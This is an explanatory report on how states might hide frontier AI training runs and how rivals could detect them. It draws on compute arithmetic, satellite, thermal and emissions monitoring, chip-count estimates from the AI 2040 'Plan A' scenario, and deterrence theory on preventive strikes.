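# Detecting covert frontier AI training runs and the effect of detection on strategic stability

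## What a covert training run is and why its detection matters

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A frontier run is one at or near the largest scale of its day. A run is covert when a state or its firms hide it from rivals, either at a secret site or inside a publicly known data centre. Whether a rival could find it depends partly on the engineering of chips, power and cooling, and partly on ordinary intelligence work. Detection affects the risk of war because some strategists expect states to sabotage or attack each other's AI programmes rather than let one of them gain a decisive lead, and a state planning to do so must first identify its target.

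### Chips, power and people

In the first stage of a training run, chips feed text to the model in batches, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjust the weights so that it predicts slightly better. They repeat this an enormous number of times. In a later stage of the same run, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the chips adjust the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

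Researchers measure a training run's size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the first stage of training is six operations per active weight per token (a word or piece of a word). In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the nonprofit institute Epoch AI describes a hypothetical model with 4 trillion active weights and 2,000 trillion tokens of training data. The rule gives 6 × 4 trillion × 2,000 trillion, or about 5e28 FLOP (a 5 followed by 28 zeros).

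Nobody is known to have trained anything that large. The biggest run with a published estimate is Grok 4, which the company xAI released in 2025 and which Epoch AI puts at about 5e26 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, for some years the standard chip for this work, would need about 40,000 years to do it. To finish in 100 days takes a great many of them:

- 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run must average about 5.8e19 operations per second.
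- An H100 peaks at about 1e15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, assume that 40% of the peak is useful, which leaves 4e14.
- Dividing 5.8e19 by 4e14 gives about 145,000 chips.
- On the same authors' assumptions a server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, and cooling and electrical losses add a tenth. That makes 1.4 kilowatts a chip and about 200 megawatts in all, roughly the demand of 200,000 American homes.

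These figures are rough. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. Spread over 100 days, that comes to about 102,500 chips and 130 megawatts, well below the figures above. Most of the difference comes from chip speed, since 246 million chip-hours for 5e26 FLOP implies that each chip did about 5.6e14 useful operations per second rather than 4e14. Epoch warns that its inputs rest largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague". Even for models that developers have publicised, the estimates Epoch labels "confident" have an error band of a factor of three in either direction, and its "speculative" ones a factor of thirty.

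The number of chips and the power a run needs also depend on its length and the type of chip. A 200-day run needs half as many chips as a 100-day run with the same compute, though Epoch AI estimates that beyond about nine months a developer does better to start later with better hardware and methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. Epoch's hypothetical 5e28 FLOP run uses a later generation of Nvidia hardware, and scaled down to the size of Grok 4's run, it would need about 37,000 chips and 100 megawatts.

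The compute used in frontier runs has grown faster than chips' energy efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), it has risen fivefold a year since 2020, so if runs stay the same length, their power demand roughly triples each year. Frontier runs are therefore becoming easier to notice, while a run of fixed size is becoming easier to overlook. A government worried about a rival's AI has to decide whether it fears runs of a fixed size or runs at the frontier.

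There appears to be no published FLOP estimate for the closed models of 2026, whose developers keep the weights and most technical details private, so the nearest available figure is a chip count. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said it built GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* reported that these were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which are much faster than H100s. If 100,000 of them ran for 100 days at the rate in Epoch's hypothetical run, the total would be about 1.4e27 FLOP, nearly three times the total for Grok 4. Without a published duration, this is no better than a guess at the order of magnitude.

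Building the site costs far more than the run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $30 billion per gigawatt as typical, so a 200-megawatt site would cost about $6 billion. The project also needs people besides construction workers. Developers run many smaller experiments before they commit to a long run, and Berg and Ho note that this kind of serial work may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts this workforce among the sources of evidence, since employees can blow the whistle, give inconsistent answers in interviews or talk to a foreign intelligence service. Its definition of large-scale AI work, thousands of high-end chips used over several months, includes training runs much smaller than Grok 4's.

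### Hidden sites, known sites and feared capabilities

People who discuss "detecting a covert run" tend to treat three questions as one: whether a hidden site exists, what a known site is computing, and how close the resulting model is to a capability that a rival fears.

The size of a hidden site is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, concludes that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, though it considers the larger size difficult to conceal. The Grok 4 example is about that larger size.

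Baker and colleagues describe a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining its use. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs every month. Epoch counts about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, so the run in the worked example would occupy a tenth of it for 100 days and leave the rest free for other customers.

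Most AI chips are not used for frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta had roughly another 15%. Much of the remainder served cloud customers and recommender systems, and the laboratories use part of their share for inference, which means running finished models for users. A large data centre is therefore weak evidence of a frontier run. Better evidence requires some access to the site, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can detect training hidden in declared inference work.

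FLOP is an unreliable guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI used less computation for the final run of GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, although the total including experiments was probably higher. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller competitors, and some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

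OpenAI learned what GPT-6 Astra could do by testing it. Based on those tests, the company rates the model "Critical" in cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a test using software vulnerabilities from the previous three months, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor. A foreign agency could not have learned this by counting every chip in Texas.

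An answer to one of these questions therefore leaves the others open. A secret data center may be running weather forecasts or weapons simulations, and a covert training run may not need a secret site. A rival may confirm both the site and the run and still not know whether the resulting model will be a mediocre chatbot or a system that can break into the rival's command networks. Likewise, Baker and colleagues point out that even after inspectors confirm that a model stayed under a treaty's FLOP limit, somebody still has to show that the limit addresses the danger.

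### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose an intelligence agency or an inspectorate must decide whether to raise an alarm by telling its government that a covert run is under way. There are four possible outcomes.

| | A covert run exists | No covert run exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit. Probability: the *hit rate* | False alarm. Probability: the *false alarm rate* |
| **No alarm** | Missed detection. Probability: 1 − hit rate | Correct silence. Probability: 1 − false alarm rate |

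The probabilities in each column add up to one, but those in a row generally do not. The hit rate is the chance of an alarm if a run exists. A leader who receives an alarm wants to know the chance that a run exists given that alarm, which also depends on how likely a covert run was beforehand.

The detection rate and the false accusation rate usually rise and fall together. An agency that raises the alarm at every unexplained 200-megawatt load will catch more covert runs than one that waits for a defector with documents, and it will also falsely accuse more sites such as aluminium smelters. Better evidence can improve both rates, but changing only how much evidence the agency demands improves one and worsens the other.

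A false alarm rate also needs a unit, because a rate that is low per site can still make at least one false alarm nearly certain across many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. An agency that examined all of them with a false alarm rate of 1% per site should expect five false alarms. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be over 99%.

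The hit rate also depends on which method of evasion a rival chooses. Suppose inspectors would discover a hidden site 90% of the time and the misuse of a known site 40% of the time. A rival who knows this will use the known site, so the relevant hit rate is 40%, not an average of the two. Baker and colleagues give the general rule that the overall chance of detection is that of the weakest check, with the caveat that it does not cover violators who combine small evasions of several kinds.

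### Striking, defending and waiting

A *preventive* strike is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, while a *pre-emptive* strike is meant to stop an attack that the striking side believes is imminent. Bombing a half-finished data centre because of the model it might produce next year is preventive, while disabling it because its operators are about to launch a cyberattack is pre-emptive. Much writing on AI calls both "pre-emptive", which is unfortunate because a covert training run will nearly always raise the question of whether to strike preventively.

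*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state deciding whether to start a preventive conflict before its rival obtains a decisive strategic advantage. If the state holds back, the rival gets the advantage and the state loses its chance to attack. In this model, the state would attack out of fear of how the rival will behave once it has the advantage, so even an openly declared programme could provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, likewise argues that some leaders may take preventive action when they face an AI-enabled monopoly on power. It builds on this idea with a theory of deterrence by threatened sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

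There are reasons to doubt that states would go so far. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that fear of a rival's decisive advantage has led to preventive wars, but notes that policymakers may dismiss the danger from AI as science fiction, that a strike might not eliminate the rival's programme, and that the leading AI states, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons. It does not treat these reasons as conclusive, because the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and clear evidence that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself very rapidly would make a state more likely to take a similar risk.

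*Defence* means reducing the harm a rival's AI could do, without attacking the rival's AI programme. For example, a state can repair the software flaws that a hostile model would exploit, and its own AI can help find them.

*Strategic stability* is a condition in which no rival sees an advantage in attacking first, even in a crisis. The nuclear version rests on the second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this in a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the fixed cost of acting. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

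V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is negligible, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 100, and one with a 10% chance only if it exceeds 900. Secure arsenals bring π close to zero and make the required prize unattainably large, so waiting is safe. The same paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence lacks this restraint, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and leave it unable to retaliate.

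That is a strong assumption. *Superintelligence Strategy* also considers a lesser outcome, in which AI lets a state subdue its adversaries but they can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Much of the disagreement over whether covert training would be destabilising is about whether the feared model could neutralise a second strike, and detecting a site or a run does not settle that.

False alarms and missed detections both matter under either assumption. A false alarm can lead a state to attack a data centre that posed no threat to it, and the victim, knowing this, has good reason to see the attack as aggression and retaliate. If a state misses a real run, its rival finishes the model without the state attacking, negotiating or strengthening its defences in response, and the state may learn of the run only when someone uses the model.

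## What satellites and public records reveal about AI data centres

Much of what the public knows about the size and location of AI data centres comes from the Frontier Data Centers hub, a database that Epoch AI launched in November 2025. Epoch AI compiles it from satellite images, permits and company statements, nearly all of which anyone can look up or buy, so it shows fairly well what an outsider can learn without spies. It is much less useful for judging what an outsider could learn about a concealed site, because most of the sites in it are American and their owners built them openly.

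### From a news report to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that staff usually first hear of a site from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database. For example, they learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. They knew the county but had no address, so they searched satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They then compared the new buildings there with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

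From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, with a large footprint and a flat roof. Epoch AI tells the two apart by the equipment around the building: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators (usually diesel), and a substation connecting the site to the grid. In the United States, a builder normally needs an air quality permit for the generators, and the application gives their number and capacity. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, but at the largest AI sites it increasingly falls well short.

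To estimate the site's power, staff turn to the cooling. Nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat, so the equipment that removes the heat indicates how much electricity the chips can draw. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team wants the power figure first because it can relate power to both computing capacity and cost. Staff count the cooling units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the area each unit covers. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, converts these measurements into a cooling capacity per unit. Then

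IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead,

total power = IT power × peak PUE.

IT power is the power that the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power capacity divided by that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI uses a default of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

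At a Google building in Omaha, staff counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 megawatts of cooling by standard industry conversions.

The last step goes from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead).

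The server overhead covers the other components in each server, such as memory and ordinary processors. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment in the building. For the H100 servers in the Grok 4 example, the divisor is about 1,450 watts per chip, so a site with 200 megawatts of IT power could run about 138,000 H100s.

That calculation assumes the chips are H100s, but satellite images cannot show the chip type. Epoch AI usually infers it from its estimates of which chips the owner has bought, allowing three months between sale and installation. The chip type makes a large difference to the result. Epoch AI lists Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 in Memphis with 946 megawatts and 1.11 million. By these figures, Colossus 2 has about 50% more computing power per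 megawatt, though another Epoch AI count gives Colossus 2 about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. An analyst who found an unexplained building in a closed country would have no purchase records for its owner, and might not know who the owner was.

### Errors and omissions

According to Epoch AI, product specifications allow a unit's real cooling capacity to be as much as twice or half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Results so far have been more accurate. In the two cases where staff obtained the true cooling capacity, their estimates were almost exact, and in others the model's output was between 77% and 118% of a reference value. Those percentages overstate the model's accuracy, because staff tuned it on the same reference data. Epoch AI gives a more cautious figure in a footnote, saying that an estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth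 80% of the time. For the 200-megawatt example, that gives a range of 98,000 to 193,000 H100s, which doesn't include uncertainty about the type of chip.

Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can produce a bigger error. Epoch AI staff mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated a power figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. An estimate wrong by a factor of two might have looked reasonable. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

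Staff therefore prefer to use several sources. For Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI site in Texas, they had six, which gave estimates of between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and they settled on 147. Some of the six were direct reports of the site's power capacity, so the agreement among the sources depended partly on builders who were willing to disclose information.

At its launch, the hub covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI estimated was roughly 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By late 2026 it covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, and the estimated share had risen to 46% (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%). Most of the remaining computing power is presumably not secret, because staff work on the largest sites first and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024.

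Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any news story or database, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. A single 100-megawatt site would power about 70,000 H100s, enough to complete a covert training run the size of Grok 4's in roughly 200 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* gives a much lower limit, concluding that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to hide them. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI's is about the sites people hear about, while the lower one is about what an image can show. A 10-megawatt AI facility fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs heavy cooling equipment, which is rare on a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.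 Below about 10 megawatts, the cooling equipment starts to resemble that of hospitals and supermarkets.

The direct evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from one test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its figure rests on this single analysis. Recognising data centres in a small sample is also much easier than searching for them across a country full of factories.

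### What images added at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images of two sites with the public record. It gives more detail than Epoch AI's hub about what an analyst can see, but it is not an independent check on Epoch AI, because its author had worked on the hub and drew on its material.

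One of the sites is a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before supports this. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The images also made its original promise to open by the third quarter of 2025 look unrealistic, and by April the company was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

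The earliest image of the site, from May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units. The image was interpreted in 2025, with knowledge of what Khazna had since built there. An analyst seeing the yards in May 2024, before anyone had announced a data centre on the site, would have had little reason to suspect one.

The second site is xAI's original Colossus data centre in Memphis. The local utility had published the positions and capacities of two substations. Images showed a third, about the same size as one rated at 150 megawatts, so the author inferred that it would also supply 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's plans. A photograph taken from an aeroplane was more useful to local people. By April 2025 it had shown 35 gas turbines at the site, where xAI had sought permits for 15, and after complaints the company began removing the extra ones. A satellite image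 from October showed 12.

The estimate of the site's total power was much less precise. Epoch AI's cooling calculations gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published expectation of 300. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The study largely accepts this for anything indoors, but defends the narrower use of satellite images to check construction and visible equipment.

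The most important reservation in the Federation of American Scientists' study is that analysts may be unable to identify even very large data centres from images unless they already know the location, since the buildings can be too generic. The Federation regards automated searching as mostly conceptual, partly because other industrial buildings look so similar. Clymer's result gives some reason to be less pessimistic, though his sample was too small to settle the matter. Images are also less useful once construction ends, because a working data centre looks much the same from one month to the next.

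### Heat, exhaust and electricity

Thermal images can help show whether equipment is in use, because running equipment gives off heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, as a data centre's may when its chips run constantly. It also says that ordinary satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

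SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, published one of a large site in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres (SatVu, 2025). The image shows heat from rooftop chillers and transformers, and SatVu says it makes clear which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. SatVu also described the image as showing "near-real-time" activity, but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* notes that the company had no satellite in orbit when it released the image, which came from an earlier satellite whose camera had since failed. A replacement was launched in March 2026. The site mines bitcoin, and nobody could have told from the heat alone that it was not training a model.

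Some AI companies burn gas at or near their data centres for power, and satellites can sometimes detect the exhaust. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the contiguous United States every hour in pixels of 2 by 4.5 kilometres. Single images were too noisy, so they rotated each one to make the wind point the same way, averaged two weeks of images at a time, and subtracted the pollution present before the plant opened. The method underestimated emissions at seven American power plants that have their own monitors, so they multiplied the results by 1.78.

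Gauld and colleagues first detected the nitrogen oxide plume in December 2025, within months of the first turbines starting up, and estimated emissions at 530 ± 220 kilograms an hour. After February 2026 the average was 870 ± 165. Emissions were this easy to detect largely because few of the turbines had equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, only 14 of the 69 in late July 2026. The permit for the permanent plant implies about 47 kilograms an hour, which they state their analysis could not have detected. They also needed American records to identify the source. They ruled out another gas plant about 1.5 kilometres away because its monitors showed only about 20 kilograms an hour. Other satellites could make similar measurements elsewhere, but a secretive government would not supply the monitoring data.

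Electricity records could also help locate AI data centres, which draw a large and fairly constant load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. *How to Catch a GPU* lists several other kinds of customer with the same flat pattern, including cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, refrigerated buildings and factories that run continuously. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts and up to 500 megawatts at a single site. Electricity records can therefore produce a list of places to investigate, but only if the utilities cooperate, which a foreign government could not count on.

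### A builder who wants to hide

To measure how often a search finds hidden data centres, researchers would need a list of sites that somebody had tried to hide, compiled independently of the search. Neither Epoch AI nor the Federation of American Scientists had such a list. The hub's 46% is the share of the world's AI computing power that a small organisation has managed to document. An intelligence agency with better satellites and more analysts might find much more, and a search for hidden sites might find much less, so the figure is neither a minimum nor a maximum for what a state could find.

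Secrecy would most weaken the first and last steps of Epoch AI's procedure. A secret project issues no press release, and permits may be missing or false, so analysts lose the kind of leads that took them to one county in Mississippi. In the last step, they lose the purchase records from which Epoch AI infers the chips, unless intelligence on chip shipments can replace them. The middle steps would be less affected, because a data centre must still release its heat. Concealment can weaken the physical signs too, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

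Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* concludes that a gigawatt-scale AI data centre would be substantially harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project. A rack of modern AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres. Ordinary air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so liquid has to carry it to large outdoor equipment, which satellites can photograph. The developer would also have to vet thousands of people from many organisations. Stargate Abilene, which occupies 875 acres, had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025.

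This argument is good for gigawatt sites, but weaker for the 200-megawatt run described earlier and weaker still for a slower run at half that power. It also shows only that a rival would notice something large. Abilene's chillers are easy to interpret because OpenAI is publicly known to use the site. If a government built a similar facility inside a military complex, its rivals could watch every stage of construction and still disagree about its purpose.

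### Beijing Military City

People have already suggested one such site. On 31 January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese military was building a complex of roughly 1,500 acres about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. Current and former American officials said US intelligence believed it would be a wartime command centre, far larger than the Pentagon, according to Report's *China building huge new wartime military command center in Beijing* (2025). Main construction began in mid-2024, according to Ukrainian News' *China building the world's largest military command center*, and some intelligence analysts had nicknamed the site "Beijing Military City".

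The experts whom the newspaper quoted were fairly careful. According to Taiwan News, Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US agency that studies satellite images, saw "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways" and wanted more data. Observers had seen no military presence at the site. Defense Mirror's *China Building New Military Command Center* quotes Dennis Wilder, formerly the CIA's head of China analysis, who began his assessment with "If confirmed". Global Construction Review mentions signs forbidding drones and photography, and cites a former intelligence official who expected the complex to replace a Cold War command centre in the Western Hills. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was "not aware of the details".

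The connection with AI is one commentator's inference. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank giving a personal opinion, argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could conceal a data centre campus for developing artificial general intelligence. He points out that a military site would account for heavy security, that some of the construction appears to be underground, and that the site has ample land and a nearby lake for cooling. He also compares its 1,500 acres with about 92 for Meta's planned campus in Louisiana. That comparison exaggerates how much larger the complex is than AI data centre campuses, since the one in Abilene covers 875 acres. He acknowledges that a "preliminary, non-specialist review" found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that China would try to hide any such evidence.

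Excavations, guards and a great deal of land are about as likely at a command bunker as at one containing a data centre, so they barely help distinguish the two. To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst initially gives a 2% chance that a large new military complex contains a major AI data centre. If guards and excavations are equally likely either way, seeing them leaves the chance at 2%. Now suppose that signs of power and cooling on the scale of hundreds of megawatts would be visible at 60% of complexes with such a data centre and 3% of those without. Finding these signs would raise the chance to about 29%, and a thorough search that found none would lower it to about 0.8%.

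Webster's point about hidden evidence implies that the 60% should be lower. If it fell to 3%, satellite images would no longer count for or against the theory, and the analyst would return to the original 2%. Only a general suspicion of China would then support a higher figure.

The electricity supply would be the most useful thing to observe. A command centre needs power too, but offices and bunkers would not easily explain several new high-voltage lines and a substation sized for hundreds of megawatts. Epoch AI notes that Chinese substations often sit inside a building, although the cables coming out remain visible. Once the site was in use, large banks of cooling equipment, or waste heat that stayed steady through the night, would also suggest a data centre. A lack of heat tells an analyst very little while the site is still under construction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements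 About AI Development* lists geophysical sensors as a way to detect underground construction, but here they would mostly confirm the digging that analysts already suspect.

Evidence about purchases and staff could be more decisive, such as a record of tens of thousands of AI chips going to the site or AI engineers moving to work there. Even then, the chips might be used for intelligence analysis or war planning rather than for training a frontier model.

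## Estimates of how much computing power a state could hide

An agency that cannot find a hidden building can still try to count chips. If it knows how many AI chips the world has made and where nearly all of them are, the number unaccounted for limits how much computing power a rival could be hiding. The most detailed public estimate of this number accompanies AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and a team of forecasters released in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. The team recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict it.

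Under Plan A, the two governments take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides audit. Either side could gain by holding some chips back. A supplement to the scenario estimates how many chips China could divert and how far a secret project could get with them.

### The size of the hidden stock

The supplement quoted in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could obtain without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The model assumes that China runs a competent diversion programme starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out its part of the plan.

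The scenario assumes the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval corresponds to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The median is about 1.5 million, or 0.75% of the total. These estimates count the chips China acquires and don't account for the chance that the project is later discovered. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the model's median.

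Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, gives a simpler version in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. He writes that the treaty partners could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and concludes that at least 98.5% of China's would be at audited sites. That doesn't follow, because the model's percentages are shares of the world's computing power, and China owns only a small part of that. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 9% at the end of 2025. If its share were the same in 2029, inspectors who had found 98.5% of the world's chips could be missing a sixth of China's.

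Even the smaller stock is large by the standards of 2026. 500,000 H100s, running at the useful speed assumed earlier, would perform about 1.7e27 operations in 100 days, more than three times the estimate for Grok 4. The median stock would perform ten times the Grok 4 estimate. With either stock, a covert project could train a model using more computation than any run with a published estimate. The modellers consider such a project containable because they compare its computing power with what everyone else would have in 2029, and because they expect it to do research slowly.

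A covert project with computing power equivalent to half a million H100s might need only a modest amount of electricity. The H100s themselves would draw about 700 megawatts. If performance per watt kept improving by a factor of 1.6 each year, chips five years newer could do the same work with roughly 70 megawatts, which is below the level at which Epoch AI expects sites to attract much notice.

### Research speed and later detection

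A project with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so it learns more slowly. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting the computing power for research by a factor of ten would slow an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a factor of six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If progress depended only on chips, the slowdown would be tenfold.

A reply on the project's behalf, in the comments on *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, says a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The estimate above is for a tenfold cut, and it can be extended by assuming a power law, in which each further tenfold cut slows progress by the same factor. If that factor is 6, the slowdown is 30 raised to the power log₁₀(6), or about 14, so an advance that would take the leaders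 one year would take the covert project about 14. The ends of the interval, 3.5 and 8, give about 6 and 22 years. Alexander's summary, that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, fits the middle of that range but not the lower end.

The same reply estimates a chance of around 10% that a covert project develops AI on a par with top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and a chance of about 50% that the deal collapses or badly degrades by then. By these estimates, Plan A is much more likely to fail openly than through an undetected project.

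The 10% estimate reflects two ways a covert project could fail: its rivals may discover it, or it may be too slow. They could discover it while China is diverting the chips or in any year the project operates. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has a 19% chance each year of discovering a running project. The chance of missing it in all eleven years from 2029 to 2040 is then 0.81 to the eleventh power, or about 10%. Detection during operation alone would therefore account for the whole estimate, even if every undiscovered project succeeded.

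The real chance of detection would change from year to year. A project that survives the early inspections is probably one of the better hidden, which lowers its chance of discovery in later years, while better detection methods raise it. The scenario relies heavily on better methods. By 2040 its authors are very confident that no covert project exists, mainly because they expect what the supplement calls "AI Silver Bullet" technologies. These are reliable lie detectors and a form of auditing in which an AI system examines confidential records and reports only its verdict. Without them, the authors are less sure, but still think that a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very probably be discovered.

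The model's main outputs are all estimates. Sales records and data centre locations can help researchers count today's chips, but the 200 million is a projection. The share China could divert, the competence of both governments and the yearly chance of discovery are matters of judgement. The sixfold slowdown is partly a judgement too, but most of its uncertainty comes from how fast AI software is improving now, which researchers can at least try to measure. AI Futures Project says that many of its team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, that it remains substantially uncertain, and that more work could improve the analysis considerably.

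### Ideas that leak to a hidden project

The slowdown applies only to discoveries that the covert project has to make itself. Plan A requires AI research to be public so that no company or government can hide a dangerous advance, but a covert project could read the results too. In the scenario, for example, researchers come close to a system that keeps learning from small amounts of data while in use, and companies all over the world quickly hear about it. *AI 2040* acknowledges that this would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

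In the comments on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader argued that researchers will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make restrictions on large data centres mostly useless. He wanted legal limits on sharing such work. Someone replied that Plan A does try to slow the development of new algorithms, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant said secrecy would create a problem, because if only the US and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge.

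The project's main answer is to let legal AI progress come from more chips instead of better algorithms. Covert projects benefit from new algorithmic ideas but mostly not from new chips, so the hidden stock of chips falls further behind as the legal stock grows. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this builds up "dry tinder", computing power that governments could quickly turn to dangerous research if the agreement broke down. A treaty limiting the total number of chips would avoid that problem, but each hidden chip would then be a larger share of the total.

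How much this matters depends on how many chips it takes to make a useful discovery. One participant in the discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, cites an early study of recent innovations. It found that researchers had developed and tested about two-thirds of them with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Both estimates could be right, since the study counts innovations, and a few that work only at large scale might be responsible for most of the progress. If small experiments matter more than the model assumes, having a tenth as many chips would slow a covert project by less than a factor of six.

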